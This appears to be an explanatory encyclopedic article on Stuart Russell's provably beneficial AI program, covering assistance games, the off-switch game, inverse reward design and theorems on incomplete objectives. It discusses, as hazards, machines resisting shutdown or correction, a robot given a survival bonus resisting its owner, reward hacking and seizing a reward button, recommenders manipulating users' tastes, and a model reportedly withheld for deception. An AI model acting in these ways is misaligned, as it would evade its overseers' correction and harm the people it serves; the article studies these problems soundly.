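# The Provably Beneficial AI Program and Its Influence on Alignment Research

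## What the provably beneficial AI program is and where it came from

Provably beneficial artificial intelligence (AI) is a research program that aims to change how engineers give machines their goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, leads it with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which he founded there in 2016. In the prevailing approach, which Russell calls the standard model, people specify a complete objective beforehand and the machine optimizes it. He instead proposes machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. By "preferences" he means a person's ranking of complete possible futures, including gambles over them.

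Stuart Russell argues that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a capable enough machine that pursues a written objective will eventually do something they did not want. He proposes that a machine's only aim should instead be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out unsure what they are and learn about them from what people do. Under stated assumptions, he argues, one can then prove that people are no worse off for having the machine, and in particular that it will let them switch it off.

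In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Russell wrote that he hopes for behavior that is more robust, controllable and deferential than the standard model produces.

### Agents, objectives and expected utility

AI researchers call anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them an agent. A robot vacuum cleaner that senses dirt and steers towards it is one example. An agent's objective is the quantity it tries to maximize, such as the grams of dirt it picks up. Depending on the subfield, the objective is also called a "reward function" or "utility function". Because the outcome of an action is usually uncertain, the agent chooses actions by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If the kitchen has a 50% chance of holding ten grams of dirt and is otherwise clean, the expected amount is five grams. The vacuum therefore starts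 there rather than in the hall, which certainly holds four.

Much of AI consists of methods for maximizing a given utility function. Writing for Edge, an online forum for scientists, Russell observed that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as specified from outside. If a machine then did something foolish, its designers could reply that its decisions were excellent and only the utility function was wrong. Russell rejected this excuse, arguing that we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is true, and would blame someone who had not.

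### From inferring rewards to "value alignment"

Russell himself had helped teach the standard model to most of the field. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. According to the textbook's website, as cited in Time's profile *Stuart Russell*, 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries use it. The book's final section was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the section pointed to good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusions.

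The technical basis for the later program dates from the same decade and had little to do with that question. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that raise its reward. In 1998 Russell published a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, that posed the reverse problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For example, someone who sees a driver go ten minutes out of her way to avoid a toll road might infer that she values the toll money more than the ten minutes.

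Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented working methods for the problem. It described the full set of reward functions that would make a given pattern of behavior optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing one. Two of these require a full description of what the agent would do in every situation, while the third requires only a finite sample of what it actually did. The main difficulty, which the paper called degeneracy, was that a great many reward functions fit the same behavior. The driver may care about money, but she may also dislike toll booths or enjoy the scenery. A reward of zero for everything fits too, since it makes all behavior equally good. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed behavior outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find this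 function efficiently, but it is not guaranteed to reflect the driver's real reason, a problem that critics of the program would later raise.

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, neither of which concerned the control of powerful machines. One was learning a skill by watching an expert, and the other was finding out what reward an animal or other natural system is optimizing.

Russell came to that concern later. By his own account, he had decided by 2013 that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity and that it belonged in mainstream research, where hardly anyone discussed it. That November he presented the idea to an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. Of five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, he ranked the invention of superintelligent AI above extinction, immortality, faster-than-light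 travel and a visit from a superior alien civilization.

Russell told Quanta Magazine, for *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), that a remedy for this worry began to take shape on the Paris metro in 2014. He was living in Paris, where he held the Chaire Blaise Pascal from 2012 to 2014, and was on his way to a choir rehearsal, learning his part from a recording of Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience", but no machine knows what makes human experience good. "So I tucked it away," he told Harry de Quetteville for *Will AI rule the world?* A few months later, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, he talked about IRL with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. There, Russell told Quanta, he made the connection that a machine that does not know what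 people value could use some form of IRL to find out.

The metro ride has become the program's founding anecdote, and it depends on Russell's memory. The dated record suggests a more gradual development, since he had the tool by 1998 and the worry by 2013. In 2014 he added the idea that a machine's ignorance of the objective could be useful and that designers should leave it in place. In a 2022 conversation for the profile *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell said the key part of the insight was that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent.

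By the end of 2014, Russell had published the idea in a comment on an Edge discussion about "the myth of AI". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, quoted his central proposal, that the field should change its goals and build "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". Russell called this task the value alignment problem and wrote that researchers would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk, summarized the comment in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). According to that summary, he thought concern required only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI will end the world, not proof that it will.

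His Edge essay on the utility function, from about the same time, is an early sketch of how such a machine might work. Designers would give it a very broad prior, meaning that it assigns some probability to a wide range of possible human values before seeing any evidence. They would also make it risk-averse, so that it weighs possible harms more heavily than their probability alone would warrant. Russell expected that before doing anything serious, the machine would talk with people at length and explore their literature and history to find out what they want.

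*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, set out a broader agenda. It drew on suggestions from people who attended a conference that year, and it became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Among many other points, it distinguishes two questions, "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" For example, a vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. All its parts work as built, but its instruction leaves the floor dirty.

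That agenda mentions IRL only briefly, as something that "may offer a viable approach", alongside many other topics such as corrigibility, the property of letting people correct, change or shut down a machine without resistance. The signatures are therefore evidence that thousands of people wanted such research done, not that they shared Russell's particular answer. Russell and his co-authors also conceded that nobody can straightforwardly prove that a system is beneficial, because the word has no formal meaning apart from whatever specification the engineers chose. This was awkward for a program called "provably beneficial", and the next step was to give "beneficial" a formal meaning.

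### CHAI and the first assistance games

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley on 29 August 2016, the date on its notice *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described its focus as value alignment and its main funder as the Open Philanthropy Project. Russell said in a statement in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values* that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster", and that robots would instead learn by observing people. He wanted the center to be much more than a specialty in safety, and his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* gave its aim as to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". He noted in the slides that a civil engineer says "I design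 bridges", not "I design bridges that don't fall down", and asked whether AI could define itself in the same way.

In the same year, Russell and his Berkeley collaborators, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, published the first assistance game, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). An assistance game models a person and a machine as two players who share a single payoff. That payoff is the person's, and at the start only the person knows what it is.

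A household robot has to make a drink for its new owner, and on the evidence so far it gives a 60% probability that she wants coffee and 40% that she wants tea. In this invented example, the right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −5. Making coffee at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and making tea has an expected value of 1. If the robot had no way of learning more, it would make coffee, just as it would if it were certain she wanted coffee. But it can also ask her, which tries her patience slightly, subtracting say 1, and secures the right drink, for a total of 9. The robot therefore asks. Its designers did not have to add a rule about asking or make it risk-averse, because its objective is to maximize the value to her, and asking does that best.

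The robot can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop asking. Once a few weeks of breakfasts have raised the probability that she wants coffee to 95%, making it straight away is worth 9.25, which is more than asking is worth given the annoyance to her. With these numbers, the switch comes at about 93%. In an assistance game, then, the robot defers more when it is less sure what the person wants, which is the idea's appeal and also what its critics would challenge.

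The assistance game also changes the owner's behavior. In ordinary IRL she acts as if nobody were watching, but here she knows that the robot is trying to learn, so teaching it can benefit her. She might mention, for example, that she drinks tea on Sundays. In his slides, Russell listed both effects as properties of optimal play, an incentive for the robot to ask questions first and an incentive for the person to instruct it. The robot does not develop its own desire for coffee. Russell used a similar example in his Edge essay, in which a robot with an English owner learns the desirability of tea "in all circumstances", and he stressed that the robot learns only its own part in getting people what they value.

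Two more papers followed in 2017. One presented the off-switch game, in which a machine's uncertainty about what a person wants gives it a reason to let her switch it off. The other, *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, applied the same reasoning to the objectives that engineers write down. Their machine treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designers meant, given the situations in which they developed it, and plans cautiously when it meets something new. A vacuum cleaner whose designers had tested it only on bare floors would treat the lack of a penalty for chewing up a rug as missing information rather than permission. In their experiments, the method helped reduce both the side effects of badly specified rewards and reward hacking, in which a machine scores well on the stated measure in ways its designers did not want.

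These papers gave "provably" a definite meaning. In the slides, Russell's procedure was to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and look for a theorem that the human is better off with the robot than without it. The next step was to "move the theoretical framework gradually towards reality". Any such theorem is first about the model, and how far it holds for a real system has to be established separately.

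### *Human Compatible* and the disputes that followed

Russell presented the whole case to general readers in October 2019 in *Human Compatible*, which states it as three principles for designing machines. He wrote in the preface that he also hoped to convince specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions". Most of all, he wanted them to stop defining machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve the machines' own objectives, and to judge them instead by whether their actions can be expected to achieve human objectives.

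*Human Compatible* was influential partly because Stuart Russell wrote it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called the book important because its existence proved that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth a book. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had filled that role since 2014, but Bostrom was a philosopher, while Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook.

Four groups have argued over the program, and they dispute different things.

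- The proponents, Russell and his colleagues at CHAI, dispute that AI can stay safe as it grows more capable if people go on giving it fixed objectives.
- Alignment theorists who doubt the solution accept that the danger is real, and dispute that uncertainty about preferences would keep a very capable machine deferential.
- Mainstream AI researchers who doubt the problem dispute that superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals are a realistic enough prospect to justify rebuilding the field. The NZ Herald described Russell as "something of an outlier in the AI community" for sounding the alarm.
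- Practitioners at industry labs took up parts of the program, above all the idea of learning what people want from human judgments, and dispute that they need the rest of it. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Russell's team had helped to "spec out what the desired behavior is like".

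## The case against machines with fixed objectives

Russell's proposal depends on a claim about the approach it would replace: the standard model becomes more dangerous as machines get better at it. He has made the argument in much the same form in books, essays and lectures. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. People are intelligent to the extent that they choose actions likely to achieve their objectives.
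2. AI researchers applied this definition to machines. A machine has no objectives of its own, so people have to supply them.
3. Outside artificial tasks such as chess, people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.
4. The more capable a machine is, the more harm it does by pursuing an objective that omits something people care about.
5. The standard model therefore fails as machines become more capable.

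The first two steps of the argument are mostly historical claims. The disputes are about whether people have to get the objective right beforehand, and whether a mistake in it does more harm when the machine is more capable.

### An old definition, applied to machines

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the definition to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century the theologian Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people should maximize expected value. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility, the worth of an outcome to the person who gets it. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximizing expected utility. One rule is that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea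 to water.

AI researchers settled on the idea of rational action, though some early researchers wanted to imitate human thinking. Neighboring fields had adopted rational action too. A control theorist designing a thermostat defines a penalty for rooms that are too hot or too cold and minimizes it. Statisticians minimize expected loss, the average penalty for wrong estimates. Operations researchers maximize rewards, and economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

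Russell accepts that these fields have done very well with the method. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay on digital humanism, he calls the standard model "a pillar of twentieth-century technology". But he argues that the definition suits people and not machines, because only people are entitled to pursue their own objectives.

### King Midas

Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who in the Greek legend wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food did too. Midas did want gold, but his wish was incomplete, and the power that granted it was strong enough to carry it out exactly as stated. If that power had turned only one object a day to gold, Midas would have lost one meal and asked for the wish to be withdrawn.

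In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argued more generally that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For instance, a self-driving car scored only on journey time would drive as fast as it could, because its score ignores fuel use and passengers' comfort.

The word "often" is an important qualification. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that the claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when a system pushes some quantity to an unusual maximum, but it might not when the quantity only has to reach a plausible value. For example, a self-driving car told to arrive by six has much less reason to speed than one told to arrive as soon as possible.

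Midas also could not take his wish back. In lecture slides, Russell quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire. Much of the later argument depends on the condition that we cannot interfere, because a person who can interfere effectively can correct a purpose that was wrong at first.

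### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned Russell's informal remark about extreme values into a theorem. Both authors worked at CHAI.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a limited resource restricts how much of them she can have. She cannot change the world herself, so she gives a robot an objective, called a proxy, that includes only some of these attributes. The robot then increases the proxy's value step by step until it can go no higher.

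Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of these four quantities. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

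Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with low revenue and low engagement quality but plenty of the other two attributes. The starting values are invented, and the rest follows by arithmetic.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
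| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, and the true value rises from 16 to 20. After that, the proxy score the designers see keeps improving while the true value falls. The last stretch is the most wasteful, since the system gains 0.14 on the proxy and loses 1.86 in true value. A weaker optimizer that stopped halfway would have done more good, and in this sense capability makes an incomplete objective worse.

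The first theorem explains the zeros by showing that, if the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resource to raise one the proxy includes, and score higher.

That alone need not be a disaster, and in the table the final loss is under 2 points out of 16. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, complete optimization of any incomplete proxy ends below it, whichever algorithm is used and whichever attributes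 are left out. The compactness condition holds, for example, when attributes contribute separately to total utility, each brings diminishing benefit for the resources it uses, and the resources needed for an extra unit never shrink towards zero.

The referees for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), disagreed about how surprising the paper's theorem is. In the published reviews, one referee's rough summary was that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The same referee thought the result depended heavily on the assumption that more is always better, and raised the paper's score after its authors agreed to simplify the model. Another was glad to see Russell's remark about unconstrained variables made precise.

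Both reactions seem fair. The theorem mostly makes an intuition explicit, but it also shows that the problem comes from competition for a scarce resource. A navigation program that finds a shorter road saves its driver both time and fuel. It has to trade one against the other only once such easy gains are used up, and real systems may stop well before that point.

An objective can also fail without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy that is correct except that it gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state, as if someone valued money slightly for its own sake. Suppose the real goal is worth 1,000, the intermediate state wrongly earns 50 a step, and after reaching the goal the agent must spend a long time in a state that earns almost nothing. If the agent can reach the goal only once in a hundred steps, pursuing it earns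 about 10 a step. The agent therefore scores higher on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state forever and never reaching the goal. An error of 5% of the goal's value is enough to cause this, which makes it harder to argue that a nearly correct objective will produce nearly correct behavior.

### Do recommender systems change what people want?

Russell says the harm has already begun, and his main example is social media. His slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* describe a system told to maximize clicks, which first learns what people want and then changes people to make them more predictable. He adds that the outcome gets worse as the AI gets better.

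Russell's claim that the recommender changes its users goes well beyond the table above, where the system crowds out content that users would value but the users stay the same.

An invented example shows why it might. A user with varied tastes clicks on 5 of every 10 items. The system could instead show her 100 angry political posts. She dislikes them at first and clicks on only 3 in 10, but after those 100 she has acquired the taste and clicks on 8 in 10. Over 1,000 recommendations, serving her existing tastes gets 500 clicks and changing them gets 750. Over the first 100 alone, changing them gets only 30 clicks, compared with 50. A system that counts only the next few clicks therefore has no incentive to change her tastes, while one that counts more than about 167 recommendations ahead does, even if no one tells it to manipulate users.

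The incentive exists for a system that optimizes over a long enough period and for users whose tastes shift in this way. Russell also argues that deployed systems have found and used such strategies, but he gives no data. His wording varies between papers. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he wrote that algorithms were manipulating preferences "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he still wrote that algorithms "learn to manipulate humans", but only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. The source he cites there is a *Wired* article he co-wrote, whose title calls for AI algorithms to undergo trials like those for drugs.

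Testing Russell's claim that a feed trained to maximize clicks changes users' tastes would require a randomized trial. Click records cannot settle the question, because a user can click more on a narrower range of things whether the feed has learned her tastes or altered them. The trial would randomly assign users to a feed trained to maximize clicks over months, a feed trained only on the next click, or a feed in order of posting. Researchers would measure what users wanted and believed, outside the feed, before and after the trial. Russell's account implies that the first group's tastes should change more than the other groups' and that their clicks should become easier to predict. If tastes changed equally in all the groups, the long-term objective would not be the cause. Finding no difference after a few weeks would be weaker evidence, since the change he describes could be slow.

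Russell's argument can hold without the example, because a recommender that merely crowds out what people value already shows an incomplete objective doing harm. But he would lose his most vivid evidence that a fairly simple optimizer can change the people it is supposed to serve.

### Can designers fix the objective as they go?

In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that engineers rarely set an objective and leave it unchanged. He said people should expect unforeseen effects and correct objectives when they appear, as societies do with laws. Facebook, he said, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his own point. Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one, he argued, and had already used it on a platform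 that reached billions of people.

The mathematics supports much of LeCun's argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied a version in which the person can replace the proxy, or turn the robot off, at regular intervals. They showed that she can keep making progress if the proxy always contains the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the table, those are revenue and engagement quality, where a little extra resource adds seven times as much value as it does for diversity or well-being, so the designers' proxy was the right one for a while. Once all four attributes reach 5, they bring equal returns and the guarantee no longer holds. Designers who stop the system there get the full 20.

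This guarantee holds only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. If it can be wasteful, the only strategy safe in the worst case is to turn it off immediately and gain nothing. People must also know which attributes matter most at the moment. A NeurIPS referee objected that working this out requires the person's true utility function, and that anyone who had that function could simply give it to the robot.

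Revision also requires the robot to leave people able to change its objective, and Russell thinks it breaks down here. A machine with a fixed objective will usually fail to achieve it if someone switches the machine off or gives it a different one, so a capable enough machine has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no wish to live. Russell compares the hope of "just" switching off a superintelligent machine to the hope of beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares.

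LeCun and Russell agree that objectives need revising, but disagree about whether people will still be able to revise them when machines are much more capable. The history of click-maximizing feeds partly supports each of them, because the company did correct the objective, but late. Better evidence would come from tracking, across successive generations of systems, how long developers take to notice a bad objective, how much harm it does in the meantime, and whether the system ever obstructs the correction.

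### Narrow systems and added constraints

One referee rejected the whole setup of the theorem. The referee wrote in 2020 that AI agents do specific, limited tasks, that engineers test an objective for each task until the system performs acceptably, and that general systems might never exist. The NeurIPS meta-review also listed the result's relevance to current real-world settings among the concerns.

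Russell grants much of this. In the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, he and Norvig say that the standard model applies to tasks like chess or finding the shortest path, which come with an objective built in, but that it is "probably not the right model in the long run". Russell says the model remains valid as a special case, when people can completely specify what matters within the machine's scope of action. A route planner qualifies because it can only suggest a road.

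The objection was therefore strongest while machines had a small scope of action, and it has weakened since 2020 as companies have released general-purpose agents that write software and use computers on people's behalf. Social media recommenders also complicate the objection, because they do one narrow task for billions of people and so had a large scope of action even when their abilities were limited.

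A designer could try to prevent the damage by requiring the robot to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot does hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on the proxy is a true gain. But in the table's starting position, diversity and well-being are at 7 each and together use 98 of the 100 units of resource. A robot that may not change them cannot raise the total of the other two attributes, so it does no harm but also cannot make the available improvement from 16 to 20.

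In a changing world, the rule can even cause the robot to interfere. A referee pointed out that if a tree is growing and the objective does not mention its height, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back. Designers could add exceptions for trees and everything else that changes by itself, but listing exceptions is another attempt to write down everything that matters. Russell often illustrates the difficulty of specifying what we want by saying that our third wish to a genie is always to undo the first two.

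Combining the rule with regular revision works much better in the model. The person picks the attribute that currently brings the most value for its resources and the one that brings the least, then lets the robot trade them off while keeping the others fixed. In the example, she might start with revenue and diversity. The robot moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, and the true value rises to 18. She then does the same with engagement quality and well-being, and the true value reaches 20, the maximum. The robot never has a complete objective. It needs a person who knows at each step what matters most and least to her, and who can still tell it what to do next.

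## The three principles and how to read them

Russell's alternative to the standard model rests on three principles, which he published in *Human Compatible*. He restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."
2. It "is initially uncertain about what those preferences are."
3. The "ultimate source of information" about them is human behavior.

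Together they put the assistance game into words.

The wording took a few years to settle. In lecture slides from January 2017, Russell wrote "human values" in all three principles and called behavior the "best source" of information about them. That April, he presented the idea to a TED audience in *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). In its summary, TED promised AI that could solve problems using "common sense, altruism and other human values", which is close to the misunderstanding Russell later tried to correct.

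By 2019 Russell had replaced "values" with "preferences". *Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, reprints the passage of the book that explains why. In everyday speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. Economists and AI researchers use "value" for how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell meant the technical sense, but critics kept asking whose values he planned to install and who had given him the right to choose them. He answered that installing values is the mistake he wants designers to avoid, because they would probably get the values wrong.

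The change from "best" to "ultimate" also strengthens the third principle, because whatever the machine knows about people's preferences then has to trace back to something people did. The word "best" would allow other sources, such as a moral theory that the designers find convincing.

### Whose preferences, and why only theirs

In Russell's account, preferences rank complete futures because the worth of any one part depends on the rest. A nursing job near a woman's family is a different prospect from the same job a thousand miles away. The ranking includes gambles because they show how strongly she prefers one future to another. Suppose she ranks retraining as a nurse and succeeding first, keeping her present job second, and retraining and failing last. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, and she is indifferent between keeping her job and retraining with a 70% chance of success, then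 her present job is worth 70. A machine given only this order could not determine whether a 60% chance of success would be good enough for her, but given the values as well, it could work out that it would not.

Everyone's preferences count, and Russell does not propose to merge them into one set of tastes. In the passage that Gardels reprints, he suggests that a machine could learn a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people on Earth, and remarks that Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles. ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview with Russell, summarizes his view as a framework in which AI serves the interests of all humanity and not just one user's. An assistant that got its user an earlier hospital appointment by canceling a stranger's would fail this test. The principle mentions only human preferences, so animals count only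 to the extent that people care about them.

The word "only" in the first principle rules out any goal of the machine's own. Economists study conflicting goals in principal–agent problems, where an employer has to design pay and supervision so that an employee with separate interests does what the employer wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that a robot has no interests of its own, so this conflict need not arise unless designers create it. They could easily do so by giving a household robot a bonus for its own survival. If the bonus were worth 5 on its owner's preference scale, the robot would have a reason to resist every shutdown that benefited her by less than 5. Without the bonus, it might still avoid falling down the stairs, but only because its owner would rather not pay for a new robot.

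### When uncertainty makes a difference

Being unsure of the objective does not by itself change what a machine does. Russell concedes this point, and the second principle makes little sense without it.

*A Human-Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (King, 2020) reports a talk in which Russell discussed a self-driving car whose passenger asks to go to the airport. Suppose the car considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one, the passenger is late for her flight and cares mostly about speed. Under the other, she gets carsick and cares mostly about a smooth ride. The scores are invented.

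| Driving style | Reward if she is late | Reward if she gets carsick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gentle | −2 | 8 | 3 |

If the car can learn nothing more, it should drive at medium speed, which has the highest average. A car whose designers installed the last column as its fixed objective has no uncertainty, but it also drives at medium speed, so nobody could tell the two cars apart by watching them.

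In general, if *p* is the probability that she is late, an action's expected reward is *p* times its first score plus (1 − *p*) times its second. As long as *p* never changes, that sum is a fixed reward function, so the machine still fits the standard model.

Suppose the passenger can speak, and the car can spend the first minute listening for "hurry up" or "slow down", which lowers its score by 1. If her remark shows whether she is late or carsick, the car drives fast for a late passenger and scores 10, or gently for a carsick one and scores 8. The average is 9, or 8 after subtracting the 1 for listening, which is twice what it could get without listening. The car with the fixed average objective does not listen, because nothing she can say changes its scores and listening would lower its result from 4 to 3.

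The evidence has to arrive while the machine is running. If all of it came in beforehand, the designers could work out the average and install that. This is why Russell says the main difference between the two models is the flow of preference information from people to machines at "run-time". The evidence must also be able to change the decision. If medium speed were best for both kinds of passenger, the machine would gain nothing by spending a minute listening.

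Finally, the machine must give the right answer about human preferences some probability from the start, because Bayes' rule, which it uses to revise probabilities, never raises a probability of zero. If a car's designers had ruled out carsickness, the car would have to attribute passengers' groans to something else. *Human Compatible* therefore calls for a prior that gives at least a tiny probability to every logically possible preference. Such a prior is very hard to build, although it is easy to write down.

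By the 1980s, AI researchers had stopped assuming that a machine knows the exact state of the world or the exact effects of its actions. Russell finds it puzzling that they still assumed it knows the objective. A program that recommends medical treatments, for instance, starts without information about what the patient, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers each prefer. The off-switch theorem uses the same reasoning about evidence, with a person's decision to switch the machine off as the evidence.

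### Behavior as evidence

Russell defines behavior broadly to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts and social structures. If a family has walked around a vase in the hallway for years, the unbroken vase is evidence that they want to keep it. A hospital's consent forms are evidence that people want a say in what happens to their bodies, even if a particular patient signs one without reading it.

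Commands are also evidence of human preferences, a departure from the standard model. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" has shown that she would rather be there than where she is, but not that she would accept a broken neck to get there, and the machine has plenty of other evidence that she would not.

Russell applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. If a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button and the robot's objective is to collect presses, a capable robot has a reason to seize the button. In his slides, he argues that it is a mistake to treat the press as the reward itself, because it is a human action that carries information about what the trainer wants. A robot that treats presses as information gains nothing by pressing the button itself, since its own presses tell it nothing about her.

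Behavior can be misleading evidence of what people want. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses by making a mistake. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude from the losing move that the player wanted to lose. That conclusion would be correct if behavior defined what people want, but Russell rejects that definition. He wants the machine to infer which preferences, combined with a realistic account of how people think, would make the observed behavior likely.

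That account has to be fairly detailed. Russell notes that people organize what they do in layers. For example, someone commits to writing an essay, then to writing its introduction, and only then chooses words. A machine that treated each keystroke as a new choice among all possible futures would badly misunderstand the writer.

The result also depends on how reliable the passenger's remark is. Suppose it points to her real preference only 80% of the time, perhaps because she says "hurry up" out of habit. Acting on it is worth 6.4 on average, or 5.4 after subtracting 1 for listening, which is still more than 4. At 60%, the remark is worth nothing, and the car should drive at medium speed whatever she says.

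The program has not solved the deeper problem of separating what people want from how well they pursue it. The losing move is equally consistent with a player who wants to win but plays badly and one who wants to lose and plays brilliantly. Watching more games will not help the machine tell which is true unless it already knows something about how well people play. If the designers supply that knowledge and get it wrong, the machine will draw wrong conclusions about what people want.

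### Common misreadings

Russell's principles are for the people who design the machine, though readers often take them for an updated version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's stories, the laws are rules inside the robot that forbid it to harm people and require it to obey them and protect itself. In King's account of the talk, Russell's principles are "informal" and designers use them during development. Typing the first principle into a robot as an instruction would achieve little, since a designer would still have to supply the prior, the model of human behavior and a planning method. The content also differs, since Asimov's robots must obey orders unless doing so would harm people, while Russell's machine weighs an order as evidence and has no law of self-protection.

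Under the third principle, a machine learns what people want from their behavior, but it is not required to imitate that behavior. If a father shouts at his children and then apologizes, a machine that copied him would shout too, while one that learned from him would consider both actions and probably conclude that he wishes he shouted less. It might learn from a burglar that he wants money, but that would give it no reason to rob anyone, because the householders' preferences count too.

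The last misreading is that the program needs machines whose goals match ours perfectly. Russell is partly responsible, since he himself called the task "value alignment". He soon used the phrase regularly as a heading in his talks, including a Cambridge lecture that Krakovna (2015) describes in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*.

Russell now regrets the word. In October 2026 he gave an interview to The Information, shortly after OpenAI had scrapped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said of the decision, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a more detailed Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said people assume that the only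 solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

He is much closer to restating the second principle than to giving up on his own program, despite how the headline sounds. A machine that already knew exactly what people wanted would have no need to ask them. His regret is about a word that suggests a finished state. A machine that is never perfectly aligned must be wrong about something, so its safety depends on whether it keeps accepting correction, and his position leaves that hard question open.

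### Are preferences the right target?

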